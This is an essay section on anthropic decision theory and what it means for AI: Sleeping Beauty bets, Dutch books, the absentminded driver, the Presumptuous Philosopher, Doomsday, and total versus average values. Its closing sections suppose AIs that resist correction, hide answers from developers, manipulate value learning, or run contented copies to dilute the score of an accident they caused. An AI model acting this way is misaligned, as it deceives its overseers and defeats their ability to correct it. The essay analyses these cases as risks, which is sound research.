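In the second row, Beauty thinks on waking that she has a one-third chance of losing $20 and a two-thirds chance of winning $5 twice. The expected loss and gain balance, so she accepts the bet for the extra cents. After heads she has won $15 and lost $20, and after tails she has lost $15 and won $10.

Joseph Halpern's 2005 attempt at a Dutch book against 1/3 shows why the betting rules matter. Beauty's Sunday bet wins $15 after heads and loses $15 after tails. A second bet, on waking, loses $20 after heads and wins $10 after tails. If the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday, Beauty can infer the day from the offer, and she refuses. If he offers it at every waking, she finishes $5 ahead after tails. She is certain to lose only if he misleads her about which scheme he is using.

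Briggs also proved that CDT with thirding and EDT with halving are safe from Dutch books if the agent is sure that she bets the same way at wakings she cannot tell apart, and if accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin. Someone who has not already chosen between CDT and EDT therefore can't use betting arguments to choose between SSA and SIA.

One of the safe pairings can also fail when the problem changes slightly. In Michael Titelbaum's version, Beauty sees a piece of coloured paper each time she wakes. A die roll determines whether the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. She learns nothing about the coin or the day from the colour, so it shouldn't affect what she pays.

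But suppose she uses double halving and sees red. Before the experiment there were four equally likely combinations of coin and die. Seeing red rules out only heads with blue paper on Monday, because after tails she was bound to see red on one of the two days. Tails now has a probability of 2/3. If she follows EDT and expects to treat red and blue paper alike, she still counts two coupons after tails, and her top price rises from 67p to 80p. A UDT agent evaluates "buy on either colour" as one policy and still pays at most 67p.

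In 2017, Vincent Conitzer used situations of this kind to argue that EDT agents can be vulnerable to a Dutch book whichever answer they give to the Sleeping Beauty problem. AI instances will often be in such situations, since two copies of a program rarely receive exactly the same input. A different time stamp or user name could make a sound pairing unsound.

How much a Dutch book proves is disputed. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* gives an example in which someone can exploit CDT agents even though each is choosing sensibly given what the others do. An agent who left her box shut would have faced an expected loss of $15. That may be a good defence of the agent's rationality, but a developer who pays for every copy's losses still has good reason to care about them.

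### A conflict without copies or amnesia

The trouble can also arise without memory loss, as in a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky posed in 2009 that uses copies of a person. A hidden digit of pi determines whether eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red rooms, or the reverse. Those in green rooms must decide together whether to give $1 to everyone in a green room and take $3 from everyone in a red one. Before anyone wakes, a plan to say yes can be expected to lose $20 on average. But a copy who wakes in a green room becomes 90% confident that most rooms are green, and calculates that saying yes will gain $5.60 on average.

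A LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh replied that the copies were unnecessary, since twenty ordinary people could each draw a marble from a bucket and face the same conflict.

A later version uses ten people who want to raise money for charity. They go to separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. One of them, picked at random, becomes a "decider" if the coin lands heads, and nine do if it lands tails. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider must say "yea" or "nay".

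| | Donation after heads (one decider) | Donation after tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten people could plan together, they would choose "nay", because it guarantees $700, whereas "yea" gives an average of $550. But if you are one of them and learn that you are a decider, ordinary Bayesian reasoning says you should now be 90% confident of tails, since you had a 10% chance of being a decider after heads and a 90% chance after tails. If everyone says "yea", you now expect a donation of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. That is more than the $700 from "nay", so you now prefer "yea", even though you preferred "nay" when planning and already knew that someone would be a decider.

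Your 90% probability of tails is correct. In a thousand repetitions, about 5,000 people would learn that they were deciders, and about 4,500 of them would be in a group that got tails. But those 4,500 people share control of only about 500 donations. The other 500 deciders have misleading evidence, and each of them controls a donation alone. In every group, nine of the ten people will guess the coin correctly, but when it lands heads, the one who guesses wrong is the only decider.

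The figure of $910 would be right if every decider controlled a separate donation, worth $1,000 or $100 for "yea" and $700 for "nay". Saying "yea" would then raise an average of $4,550, against $3,500 for "nay". There are five deciders on average, so that is $910 per decider for "yea" and $700 for "nay". A person who switches to "yea" in the original game treats a decision shared by nine people as if it were theirs alone.

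One repair divides the donation among the people responsible for it. A decider who says "yea" then expects credit for 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and one who says "nay" expects 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. This restores the original plan without changing the probabilities anyone assigns to the coin. Nick Bostrom suggested such a division to Yudkowsky, who was uneasy about it. It looks ad hoc, since the charity receives the full donation however many people chose it. The policy calculation gets the same result without dividing the credit, because it counts each possible donation once.

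A CDT decider reasons differently because she takes the other deciders' answers as fixed. If she expects them to say "nay", she gets $700 by agreeing and only 0.1 × $100 = $10 by saying "yea". If she expects them to say "yea", she gets $910 by agreeing and only 0.1 × $700 = $70 by saying "nay". Either answer is therefore stable once everyone expects it. An EDT agent who assumes that all deciders answer alike compares $910 with $700 and says "yea", which costs the charity an average of $150.

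*Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* defends something close to standard Bayesian reasoning in the version without copies, adding only that people may randomise their decisions. It warns against rejecting standard methods just because someone has made a mistake on a tricky problem. That warning seems right when applied to the update itself. An AI that refused to learn from being a decider would also be worse at predicting the coin, which it may need to do for other reasons.

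Paul Christiano imagines a similar case with a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. It shows that a mathematical statement is true, and he had thought the statement as likely as not. He should bet as though it were 99% likely, which means risking at most $99 to win $1.

Now suppose that many copies of an AI use such calculators, and each cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true", and if it is false, 1% do. Suppose a copy that sees "true" updates to odds of 99 to 1, and then also counts 99 times as many copies winning if the statement is true as losing if it is false. It will bet at 9,801 to 1, because it has used the calculator's reliability twice, although each step looks reasonable separately.

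### The case for updating anyway

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post from 2024, defends agents that combine EDT with SIA, or with SSA and a large reference class. It rejects the assumption that a belief is reasonable only if acting on it produces good decisions. On that assumption, a person who was 60% confident in EDT and 40% confident in CDT would have to change how she forms beliefs about the world because she was unsure which decision theory was right. She might also have to form different beliefs depending on whether she was selfish. The post rejects these implications as bizarre and argues that beliefs should be based on evidence.

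It offers an argument for updating that does not mention bets. Suppose I want to know how strongly my observation x supports some world w. I can split the question in two:

P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × (observers in w who see x ÷ all observers in w)

The fraction treats me as equally likely to be any observer in that world. The result then depends on how likely I was to exist. If I was certain to exist in any world suited to my existence, the formula gives SSA with everyone in the reference class. If my chance of existing rises in proportion to the number of observers, that number cancels out and the formula gives SIA.

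If only Beauty's own wakings are counted, everyone sees the same thing in both worlds, so the fraction is always 1. SSA then leaves the odds of heads to tails at 1:1, and SIA makes them 1:2. The argument shows what SSA and SIA disagree about, but it doesn't give anyone a way to find out how likely she was to exist. A supporter of the minimal reference class will also reject the fraction, because she thinks she was never equally likely to be somebody else.

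The post argues that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, nobody can exploit her, because she will see that the two bets together guarantee a loss and commit to refusing the second. If she cannot, she must choose on waking with the beliefs she has then. She thinks tails is likely, so the second bet looks good whether or not she took the first. The post says she has no reason to give weight to the outcome that didn't happen, because that world does not exist. On this view, departing from a plan one would have made earlier isn't irrational if one is no longer in the position from which the plan looked best.

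It also points out that refusing to update can do worse. Ten people are in a room, and a coin toss decides whether one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket or all ten do. Each person in a red jacket may accept a bet that pays her $5 after heads and costs her $1 after tails. (The post leaves the prize as a variable, and $5 is one value that works.)

Suppose you find yourself in a red jacket, care only about your own money, and are offered a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If you keep the probability of heads at 1/2, you calculate an average gain of $2 and accept. But before the toss, a plan to accept if you got a red jacket had only a 1/20 chance of winning $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1, an average loss of 25 cents. Someone who updates on the jacket gives tails a probability of 10/11 and rightly refuses.

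This is a good objection to an agent that ignores evidence and then judges each act separately, but it doesn't affect an agent that compares policies. The policy "accept if I get a red jacket" loses 25 cents on average when judged from before the toss, so that agent refuses too. The post itself says that it makes no difference to an updateless agent which anthropic rule shapes its beliefs.

In the comments, a critic replied that an updating agent should rewrite itself to stop updating if it expects its later selves to act against its present preferences and cannot work out the best policy in advance. Most agents that ever exist would then descend from agents that had done this, and the critic thought it would be odd if the correct way to reason were one that almost no agent used. The post's author did not see this as a problem, because an agent has a reason not to update only if its predecessors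 bound it.

The critic then asked which beliefs the agent should freeze when it rewrites itself. The author answered that it should freeze the ones it holds at the time. But an agent that decides to freeze today's beliefs could equally decide to return to those it held at fifteen, reasoning that it would have frozen them then if it had known how. Neither the critic nor the author settled how far back the agent should go.

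The author's answer would be a problem for the AI in the Doomsday example, which used SSA to raise the probability of an early end from 1% to 91%. If the AI became updateless only afterward and froze the beliefs it then held, it would keep the 91% permanently.

The defence concedes that an agent able to plan ahead would bind itself, which matters for AI because a developer can always plan ahead. It also accepts that EDT with anthropic updating can recommend what critics call "managing the anthropic news". For example, an agent might buy a lottery ticket and arrange to be copied a million times if it wins, so that it can expect to find itself among the winners. The post considers this counterintuitive but no worse than other odd results of EDT. It is more worrying in an AI, which might be able to make the copies.

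### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes the same conflict between a plan and its execution in a problem with no coin and no copies. A driver must leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

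If the driver must do the same thing at both exits, his best plan is to keep driving, which earns 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 2, so he wants to abandon his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an exit and has learned nothing new.

The conflict remains even if he can toss a weighted coin at each exit. If he continues with probability p, the plan has an expected payoff of 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Under this plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he should be 60% confident that it is the first. If he then recalculates the best p, assuming his new choice will apply at both exits, he gets 1/3.

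This is another form of the double-counting that occurs when EDT is combined with SIA. The driver counts the second exit once in his beliefs and again in the effects of his choice. Barton Lipman found that a driver who reasons consistently in this way takes each exit he reaches with probability 5/9. By the formula above, that earns him only about 1.19 on average.

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who treats himself at each exit as a separate decision-maker and takes what he does at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he expects to continue at the other exit with probability 2/3. He then has a 60% chance of being at the first exit and a 40% chance of being at the second. If he leaves now, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he can expect an average of 2 if he is at the first exit, and he ends up at the motel, which is worth 1, if he is at the second.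 His expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan.

This driver is using CDT with thirding. In this and other problems where the agent forgets, an agent that reasons this way and follows the ex ante optimal policy will not want to depart from it. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extended the approach to games with several players and proved that every finite game has at least one stable solution of this kind.

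However, a stable policy may not be the best one. The driver at the exit is indifferent between leaving and continuing, so his reasoning permits the 2/3 plan but doesn't lead him to it. In the charity problem, "nay" and "yea" are both stable for deciders who follow CDT, although one raises $150 less than the other. The same would be true of nine copies of an AI, since SIA would give each of them the same 90% confidence in tails. CDT with thirding is therefore "compatible with" the best policy but doesn't guarantee it. An AI that initially expects its copies to choose badly can keep choosing badly with them, even though every copy calculates correctly.

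Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older reading of such problems that suits AI well, in which the forgetful decision-maker can stand for an organisation whose members share the same interests but cannot communicate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues likewise treat team games and the absentminded driver as examples of the same phenomenon in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. A team that can agree on a plan beforehand can choose the best of the stable solutions, and the policy calculation does this for an AI automatically.

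### Agents that might be inside a prediction

CDT has a further problem when something predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what the predictor has already done. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines a proposal to fix this by changing what the agent believes about where it is. The predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent, and the agent cannot rule out being that simulation. If it is the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to fill that box.

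In their example, the visible box holds $1,000 and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. Taking only the closed box then has a 1/2 chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1,000, for an average gain of $499,500. A CDT agent with this belief therefore takes only the closed box, as a UDT agent would.

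The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right 75% of the time, the agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or guess at random. The real agent always chooses, and a simulated one also chooses in half the cases, so the problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Halving gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being in the simulation, and thirding gives it 1/3.

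Cooper and colleagues examine how far this approach extends. Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates with another system, and F(p) the probability that the other system cooperates. If F(p) is a suitable polynomial, the agent can treat the other system as running a fixed number of simulations of the agent and acting on the results. In one example, a woman faces a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, who wakes twice and decides each time. The formula for the twin's behaviour is the same as if the twin ran three simulations of the woman at each waking and followed the majority five-sixths of the time. That makes six simulations and one real woman, so the woman gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

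For other smooth relationships, they offer a more direct rule for assigning self-locating beliefs that requires no simulations. With these beliefs, CDT always allows the ex ante optimal policy. But it may allow other policies too, so following CDT still doesn't guarantee the optimal one.

The method can fail when F(p) is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues report that in some such scenarios, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best policy in every case. As an invented example, suppose the predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if the agent's probability of taking only that box is at least one half, and otherwise leaves it empty. The best policy is to take only the closed box with a probability of exactly one half, which guarantees the $1 million and adds the other box's $1,000 half the time.

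A CDT agent will randomise only if its two options look equally good. Let s be the probability it gives to being a simulation whose choice fills the box. Taking one box gains s × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − s) × $1,000, and these balance only if s is 1/1,001. If the visible box held $2,000 instead, the best policy would still be one half, but s would have to be 1/501. The agent's probability of being in a simulation would therefore have to depend on the size of a prize. When F(p) is smooth, changing the prize usually changes the best policy as well, and the agent's beliefs can change with the policy, but at a jump in F(p) the best policy can stay the same when the prize changes.

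An AI could encounter a jump like this if another system cooperated only with partners above a fixed threshold of reliability. An AI that compares policies would find the threshold directly, without needing any belief about whether it was inside the other system's prediction.

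## Does the choice of anthropic principle come back as a choice of values?

An AI that compares policies needs to know how much each result is worth, even though it doesn't need to know which copy it is. Beauty got her top price of 67p by adding up values across wakings. At a price of 60p, she gains 40p at each of two wakings after tails, and she counted that as 80p. She could instead have valued the result at 40p, because that is her gain at each waking. With the same coin, wakings and decision theory, she would then pay less for the coupon.

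### The coupon under average values

The incubator version, with one person after heads and two after tails, shows this most clearly because the average is taken over separate people. Each of them wants to maximize the average gain per person. If everyone buys at £x, the average gain is −x after heads and 1 − x after tails. The expected average gain is therefore ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so they buy at any price below 50p. People who instead want to maximize the total gain agree with them on every fact, but at 60p they buy and the people who care about the average refuse.

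Armstrong also describes a single Beauty with average values. She takes her winnings as chocolate, eats it at once, and cares only about the pleasure she will remember a week later. Because of the drug, she will remember only one helping even if she had two, so the second helping adds nothing to the pleasure she cares about.

The prices of 67p and 50p match what a CDT agent with total values pays under SIA and SSA respectively. Agents that use neither principle therefore act as if they used SIA when they have total values, and as if they used SSA when they have average values.

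Average values also bring back SSA's trouble with the reference class. Let there be Ω outsiders whom the experiment does not affect but whose welfare counts towards the average. Buying then lowers the average by x/(1 + Ω) after heads and raises it by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) after tails. These balance when

x = (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω)

| Outsiders (Ω) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
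| Highest price | 50p | 57p | 60p | 62p | 65p | 67p |

At 61p, someone who counts two outsiders refuses the coupon, and someone who counts three buys it. The outsiders gain and lose nothing either way.

Armstrong points out that this resembles what happens to SSA when its reference class grows, and the match is exact. With N outsiders in the reference class, SSA gives heads a probability of (N + 2)/(3N + 4) and tails a probability of (2N + 2)/(3N + 4). The tails probability is the same as the formula for the price, with N in place of Ω.

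Turning the choice of reference class into a choice of values is still some progress. SSA gives no reason to include a stranger in the reference class or exclude her, but whether her welfare should count is a moral question, and people know how to argue about moral questions. Someone who cares only about the average welfare of her own copies can ignore outsiders, and her price stays at 50p.

A developer could unintentionally give an AI average values by instructing it to maximise mean satisfaction per user. An instruction to maximise the sum of all users' satisfaction would give it total values. When the number of users is fixed, the two instructions rank every option identically, so ordinary testing would not reveal the difference.

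### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In a story meant as an objection to SIA, a philosopher tells physicists that his own existence proves the universe is large. Wei Dai turned the story into a decision problem for UDT. Two theories are equally well supported. On the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the second it contains a trillion times as many. An experiment costing $1 would show which is true. If the physicists skip it and assume the larger universe, they will build a power plant based on that theory. If they are wrong, the plant will explode and kill someone.

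A UDT agent keeps a weight of 1/2 on each theory, but its decision procedure runs about a trillion times as often in the larger universe. For simplicity, let the smaller universe contain one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion, and let D be the dollar value of a life.

| | Cost if the universe is the smaller one | Cost if it is the larger one | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the experiment, total values | $1 | $1 trillion | about $500 billion |
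| Skip it, total values | D | 0 | D/2 |
| Run the experiment, average values | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Skip it, average values | D | 0 | D/2 |

With total values, the philosophers should run the experiment only if a life is worth more than about $1 trillion, whereas with average values they should run it if a life is worth at least $2.

Dai describes the total-values policy as saving a trillion people a dollar each for every person killed. He compares it to Yudkowsky's question of whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eyes of an enormous number of people. Someone who thinks that no number of saved dollars can justify a death will find the philosopher's advice appalling, and may take this as evidence against SIA. On Dai's analysis, that person is really objecting to adding up small benefits. This is what he means when he writes that UDT converts anthropic problems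 into ethical ones. The question of how much more probable the larger universe is, given that I exist, becomes a question of how much a small saving matters when a trillion people receive it.

He saw three ways to respond. People with firm views about probability and weak ones about ethics can adjust their ethics to fit, while people with firm ethical views can adjust their views about probability. The third response is to deny that the two subjects should be connected so closely, and reject the whole approach. Dai has wavered between the first two. He once argued for counting some individuals less than others, by a measure based on complexity, and at another time suggested that the choice of a prior may be more or less arbitrary.

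The total-values philosopher also resists evidence, much as SIA's philosopher does. Suppose the physicists run the experiment anyway, it gives the wrong answer one time in a million, and it indicates the smaller universe. If the universe is the larger one, a million of its trillion philosophers see this misleading result, compared with one philosopher who sees it in the smaller universe. With total values, the policy of still betting on the larger universe is therefore worthwhile at odds of up to a million to one. With average values, the philosophers accept the result and bet on the smaller universe at similar odds.

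Armstrong's version has a ratio of a trillion trillion, and he accepts that an altruistic philosopher with total values will bet at those odds. He considers this no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility with large utilities and small probabilities. This explains reasonably well why the bet makes sense to the philosopher, but it will reassure only people who are comfortable with such gambles in general, and an AI's developer might well not be.

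Defenders of the philosopher sometimes reply that estimates of the size of the universe have kept growing, so anyone who had always bet on a larger one would have done well. But the steady-state theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang theory did, and was rejected. Even a few dozen correct bets without a loss would be poor support for odds of a trillion to one.

### A bet on human survival

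Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in the same way. An event X has probability p and would ensure humanity's survival. Ω is now the total number of humans who will ever live if X happens, and ω is the smaller total if it does not. A second event, Y, is independent of X and also has probability p. The agent chooses between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens.

To an agent with total values, each coupon is worth p, so it has no preference. To an agent with average values, £1 is worth less in a larger population. The X coupon pays only if humanity survives, so it is worth

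p/Ω

The Y coupon can pay whether or not humanity survives, so it is worth

p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

If p = 0.5, ω = 100 billion and Ω = 10 trillion, the X coupon adds an expected 0.05 trillionths of a pound to the average, and the Y coupon adds about 2.5 trillionths. The agent values the Y coupon about 50 times as highly as the X coupon, even though it thinks both events are equally likely.

Someone who saw these choices and assumed the agent valued money in the usual way would conclude that it gave humanity a 1 in 101 chance of surviving. SSA gives the same figure, because it multiplies the odds of an early end by Ω/ω, which is 100. But the agent itself still puts the chance at 50%. Armstrong concludes that what looks like a fear of doom is a quirk of average values.

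This correctly describes the agent's beliefs, but the agent's actions can be just as extreme. In the earlier Doomsday example, an AI following UDT took a precaution only if the loss it would prevent, B, was more than 100 times its cost, C. That calculation counted B and C at full value whether the series of AIs ended at ten billion instances, which had a 1% probability, or at ten trillion.

If the AI cares about the average per AI instance, the precaution is worth taking when

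0.01 × (B − C)/10 billion > 0.99 × C/10 trillion

This simplifies to B > 1.1C, which was the threshold for an AI that used SSA and believed the end was 91% likely. So UDT moderates this AI only if the AI does not average over all AI instances.

The result assumes that the precaution doesn't change how many instances will exist. An agent with average values has no special reason to prolong the series, since adding members whose lives are exactly average doesn't change the average. It is more likely to rush to use resources before the series ends than to try to prevent that end. *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* gives an example in which a disaster in ten years has a 50% chance of ending humanity, and the agent can consume some resources now or wait twenty years. An agent that only wanted the resources for itself would wait if they would then be worth more than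 twice as much. With the population figures used for the coupons, an agent with average values would wait only if they would be worth more than 101 times as much. An AI with average values could empty a long-term research fund even if it made the same forecasts as everyone else.

An agent with average values may also favor creating people to dilute a harm. In a thought experiment called UN++, a world government commits to creating many more humans if damaging gamma-ray bursts occur. Under SSA, this commitment seems to make the bursts less likely, which is absurd. Under ADT with average values, the plan has no effect on the bursts but still looks worthwhile. If 10 billion people each lose one unit of welfare, and the government then adds 990 billion people who lose nothing, the average loss falls from one unit to a hundredth of a unit. An AI that had caused an accident could similarly improve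 its score by running huge numbers of contented copies, without helping any victims.

Total values avoid both of these problems, but they face a different doomsday argument, from Katja Grace. It concerns the "Great Filter", which is whatever stops most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. If the filter comes late, many civilisations reach our present stage and then die out. SIA makes a late filter more probable because more observers would then exist at this stage. An ADT agent doesn't update in this way, but if it has total values, it takes into account that its near-copies in all those civilisations will make the same choice.

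Suppose that early and late filters are equally likely. If the filter is late, 1,000 civilisations reach this stage and each has a 90% chance of extinction. If it is early, only one civilisation reaches this stage, and it is safe. The ordinary chance of survival is then 55%, so waiting is worthwhile if resources will become at least about 1.8 times as valuable. The agent with total values waits only if they will become at least about 9.9 times as valuable. This higher threshold depends on the assumption that agents in distant civilisations decide as it does, which is far from obvious for AIs that different civilisations built independently.

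### What counts as selfish when there are copies

Selfish agents don't add or average anyone else's welfare, but they still have to know which individuals in which worlds count as themselves. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness that differ on this.

In the incubator's tails world there are two people, Jack and Roger. After heads, the machine creates only one of them, with equal chances. A physically selfish Jack cares about one particular body. In half of the heads cases that body never exists, so nothing that happens there matters to him. Buying the coupon at price x is therefore worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x to him, and he pays up to 67p. A psychologically selfish Jack cares about whoever has his mind. The one person in the heads world has exactly his mind, whichever body the machine used, so a loss there is always his own. Buying is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x to him, and he pays up to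 50p.

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a post by the LessWrong user Beluga, argues for the higher price by imagining a gnome who watches one of the rooms. The gnome knew that the room might stay empty, so when a person appears in it, ordinary Bayesian updating gives tails a probability of 2/3. The gnome would therefore advise a selfish person to pay up to two-thirds of the prize, and Beluga sees no reason for the person to ignore this advice. The advice suits someone who identifies with the occupant of that particular room. A psychologically selfish person can reply that he would have been in the other room if the gnome had found this one empty.

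Armstrong came to think it pointless to ask which of the two is truly selfish. People formed the concept in a world where each person has a single body and a single future, and there the two kinds of selfishness lead to the same choices. They lead to different choices when a teleporter scans a traveller, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original. The psychologically selfish traveller steps in happily, but the physically selfish one may refuse. Moving an AI to a new server is much like this, so two AIs that had behaved identically until then could react very differently on learning that their developer was about to move them.

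Armstrong sorts agents by what they value and finds that each type acts as if it followed one of the two principles. The table also lists each type's price for the coupon.

| What the agent values | Highest price for the coupon | Behaves as if it used |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, whichever copy serves it | £2/3 | SIA |
| The total, for everyone or for its copies only | £2/3 | SIA |
| The average among its copies only | £1/2 | SSA |
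| The average among everyone, with Ω outsiders | (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) | SSA with those outsiders in the reference class |
| Itself, as a mind | £1/2 | SSA |
| Itself, as a particular body | £2/3 | SIA |

The last row conflicts with what Armstrong says about the Presumptuous Philosopher. According to him, a selfish philosopher will bet on either universe at even odds, because he doesn't care what his copies win. That holds only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. In Armstrong's version, the smaller universe has one philosopher and the larger has a trillion trillion. Suppose the philosopher in the smaller universe is equally likely to be any of those who would exist in the larger. A physically selfish philosopher then has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of existing if the universe is the smaller one. He disregards worlds without him, so even though he is entirely selfish, he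 will bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one.

An AI that serves only its own user faces the same ambiguity. If "my user" means a particular person, who may not exist in the smaller universe, the AI will make the presumptuous bets. If it means whoever is the AI's user in each world, the AI will bet at even odds. Both readings fit everything a developer would normally mean by the instruction.

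Some ways of being selfish are inconsistent. Suppose that Jack, before learning his name, averages over everyone who might be him, as the psychologically selfish agent does. Once he learns that he is Jack, he stops caring about worlds that contain only Roger. Before learning his name, he would pay at most 50p for the coupon, so he refuses it at 60p. If he learned that he was Jack, or that he was Roger, he would pay up to 67p and would buy it. He therefore refuses an offer that he knows he will want once he learns his name. Armstrong argues that these preferences do not amount to a utility function over worlds. To use UDT, a selfish agent has to decide how much it values every possible world, including those where it doesn't exist.

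Even consistent selfish values can be unstable. An AI about to be duplicated may care equally about both successors and would want them to cooperate. But if each successor cares only about itself and follows CDT, they will compete, probably harming both. So the original has a reason to change its successors' values before they exist. *Where do selfish values come from?* considers whether an agent in such a position should freeze its selfish values as they are, return to earlier ones, or keep a decision theory that looks irrational. The post leaves the question open and concludes that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

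### Explaining a paradox and removing a risk

Armstrong claims that ADT resolves the Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument without clashing with intuition. Some readers think he has changed the subject. In the comments on *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, one objects that modelling anthropic reasoning as morality doesn't make it morality, and that the two should be solved separately. Another points out that the Doomsday argument is about what to believe, given one's place in the order of human births. In this reader's view, a person's preference for total or average utility is irrelevant to that, and betting on doom for strategic reasons is different from expecting it.

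The post replies that "what do I expect to see?" has no clear meaning when "I" could refer to several copies. One must first decide whether to add the penalties for the copies' wrong predictions, which leads to SIA, or average them, which leads to SSA. This is like choosing whether to score Beauty's guesses per waking or per run.

A third reader defends ADT with an example without copies. Agent A guesses how a fair coin landed. A gets $100 for correctly guessing heads, and two strangers get $100 each if A correctly guesses tails. What A should guess clearly depends on how much A cares about strangers, and no one takes this to be a defect in decision theory. Since answers can depend on values even without copies, it would be odd to demand that they not do so in problems with copies.

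A sharper objection is that ADT can make any mistake look like a preference. People who use SSA and reason badly by their own standards act just like ADT agents with average values, and one reader complains that a good theory should distinguish mistakes from preferences. A developer has some protection against this. If she gave an AI total values and it pays only 50p for the coupon, she knows it has made a mistake, even if the same choice would be consistent for an AI with other values.

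*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* disputes the idea that there is no right answer. Its example is a UDT agent that divides its concern for its future copies equally, with half following SSA's weights and half following SIA's. Suppose a machine duplicates the agent every time a coin lands tails, and all the copies go on to the next toss. After ten tosses, one copy remembers seven tails. SSA gives that exact sequence of memories a weight of 1 in 1,024, and SIA gives it about 1 in 461. The copy's decisions therefore matter about 2.2 times as much under SIA's weights as under SSA's, so the copy gives SIA that much more influence when it decides. After 100 tosses with 67 tails, the ratio is about 360.

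The post compares this to learning from ordinary evidence, and suggests that human memories may already strongly favour one principle. But the agent started by dividing its concern equally, and that division was not based on any observation. If the division had started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of SSA, the copy that remembered 67 tails would still mostly follow SSA. The agent learns from its memories which part of its existing values a decision serves, so the starting division is still a choice about values.

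For safety, what the resulting AI does matters more than whether Armstrong has explained the paradoxes. A plausible and much gloomier view is that an ADT agent simply inherits the risks of whichever anthropic principle its values imitate. The numbers support much of this view. The AI that averages over all instances has the same threshold for taking precautions as the AI that believed in doom, and the AI with total values is as hard to move with evidence as the presumptuous philosopher who relies on SIA.

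ADT still has one advantage. An ADT agent that cares only about running a power grid uses the original 1% rather than SSA's 91%, because the number of AIs that will ever exist doesn't affect anything it values. An ADT agent behaves in the frightening way only if its values give it reason to, and developers have some control over those values.

An agent that cares only about the average welfare of its exact copies avoids both the Doomsday bet and the Presumptuous Philosopher's bet, but few people would want to build an AI that cares about no one else.

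### Finding and correcting a mistake about values

A mistake about values is easier to find in at least one respect, because developers can look for it in problems without copies. Suppose a new colony is equally likely to have 100 people or 1,000. An AI can either give one colonist £1 if the colony is small or give one colonist £2 if it is large. Everyone knows who they are, so the choice doesn't require an anthropic principle. An AI with total values chooses the £2, while an AI with average values chooses the £1, since 1/100 is more than 2/1,000.

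Together with the coupon, this test can separate two AIs that otherwise look alike. An AI with average values that follows UDT and an AI with total values that uses SSA and CDT both pay up to 50p for the coupon, but the first chooses the £1 and the second chooses the £2. The first AI may have the wrong values, while the second has the intended values but acts on them incorrectly.

People also have more to say about values than about anthropic principles. Most could give an opinion on whether a benefit to a thousand people matters a thousand times as much as a benefit to one, and defend it, but few have any opinion about the right reference class.

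But a developer has to think of the question first. Total and average values agree whenever the population is fixed, and the two kinds of selfishness agree whenever nobody has been copied. If an AI is trained and tested only under those conditions, its values are left undefined in the cases where the choice between them makes a difference of a trillion to one. The AI will extend its values to those cases in a way that nobody chose.

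Correcting the mistake may be harder than finding it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes coding values directly into an agent as very challenging. The alternative is to let the agent learn its values from people, but learning future values conflicts with pursuing its present ones, which gives it a motive to manipulate the learning process. An AI with average values would expect a version of itself with total values to choose badly by its present standards, so it would have a reason to hide its answer to the question about the colony, or to steer its developers away from asking.

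An AI with a mistaken belief usually has no motive to resist correction, because accurate beliefs help it get what it wants. If it is wrong about a chemical's boiling point, for example, it benefits from being told. Anthropic principles are an exception. An AI convinced of SSA would think that switching to SIA would make it overlook a real danger, and it would have no experiment that could change its mind. It might therefore resist correction as firmly as an AI with the wrong values, so moving the mistake from probability into values may do less harm here than elsewhere.

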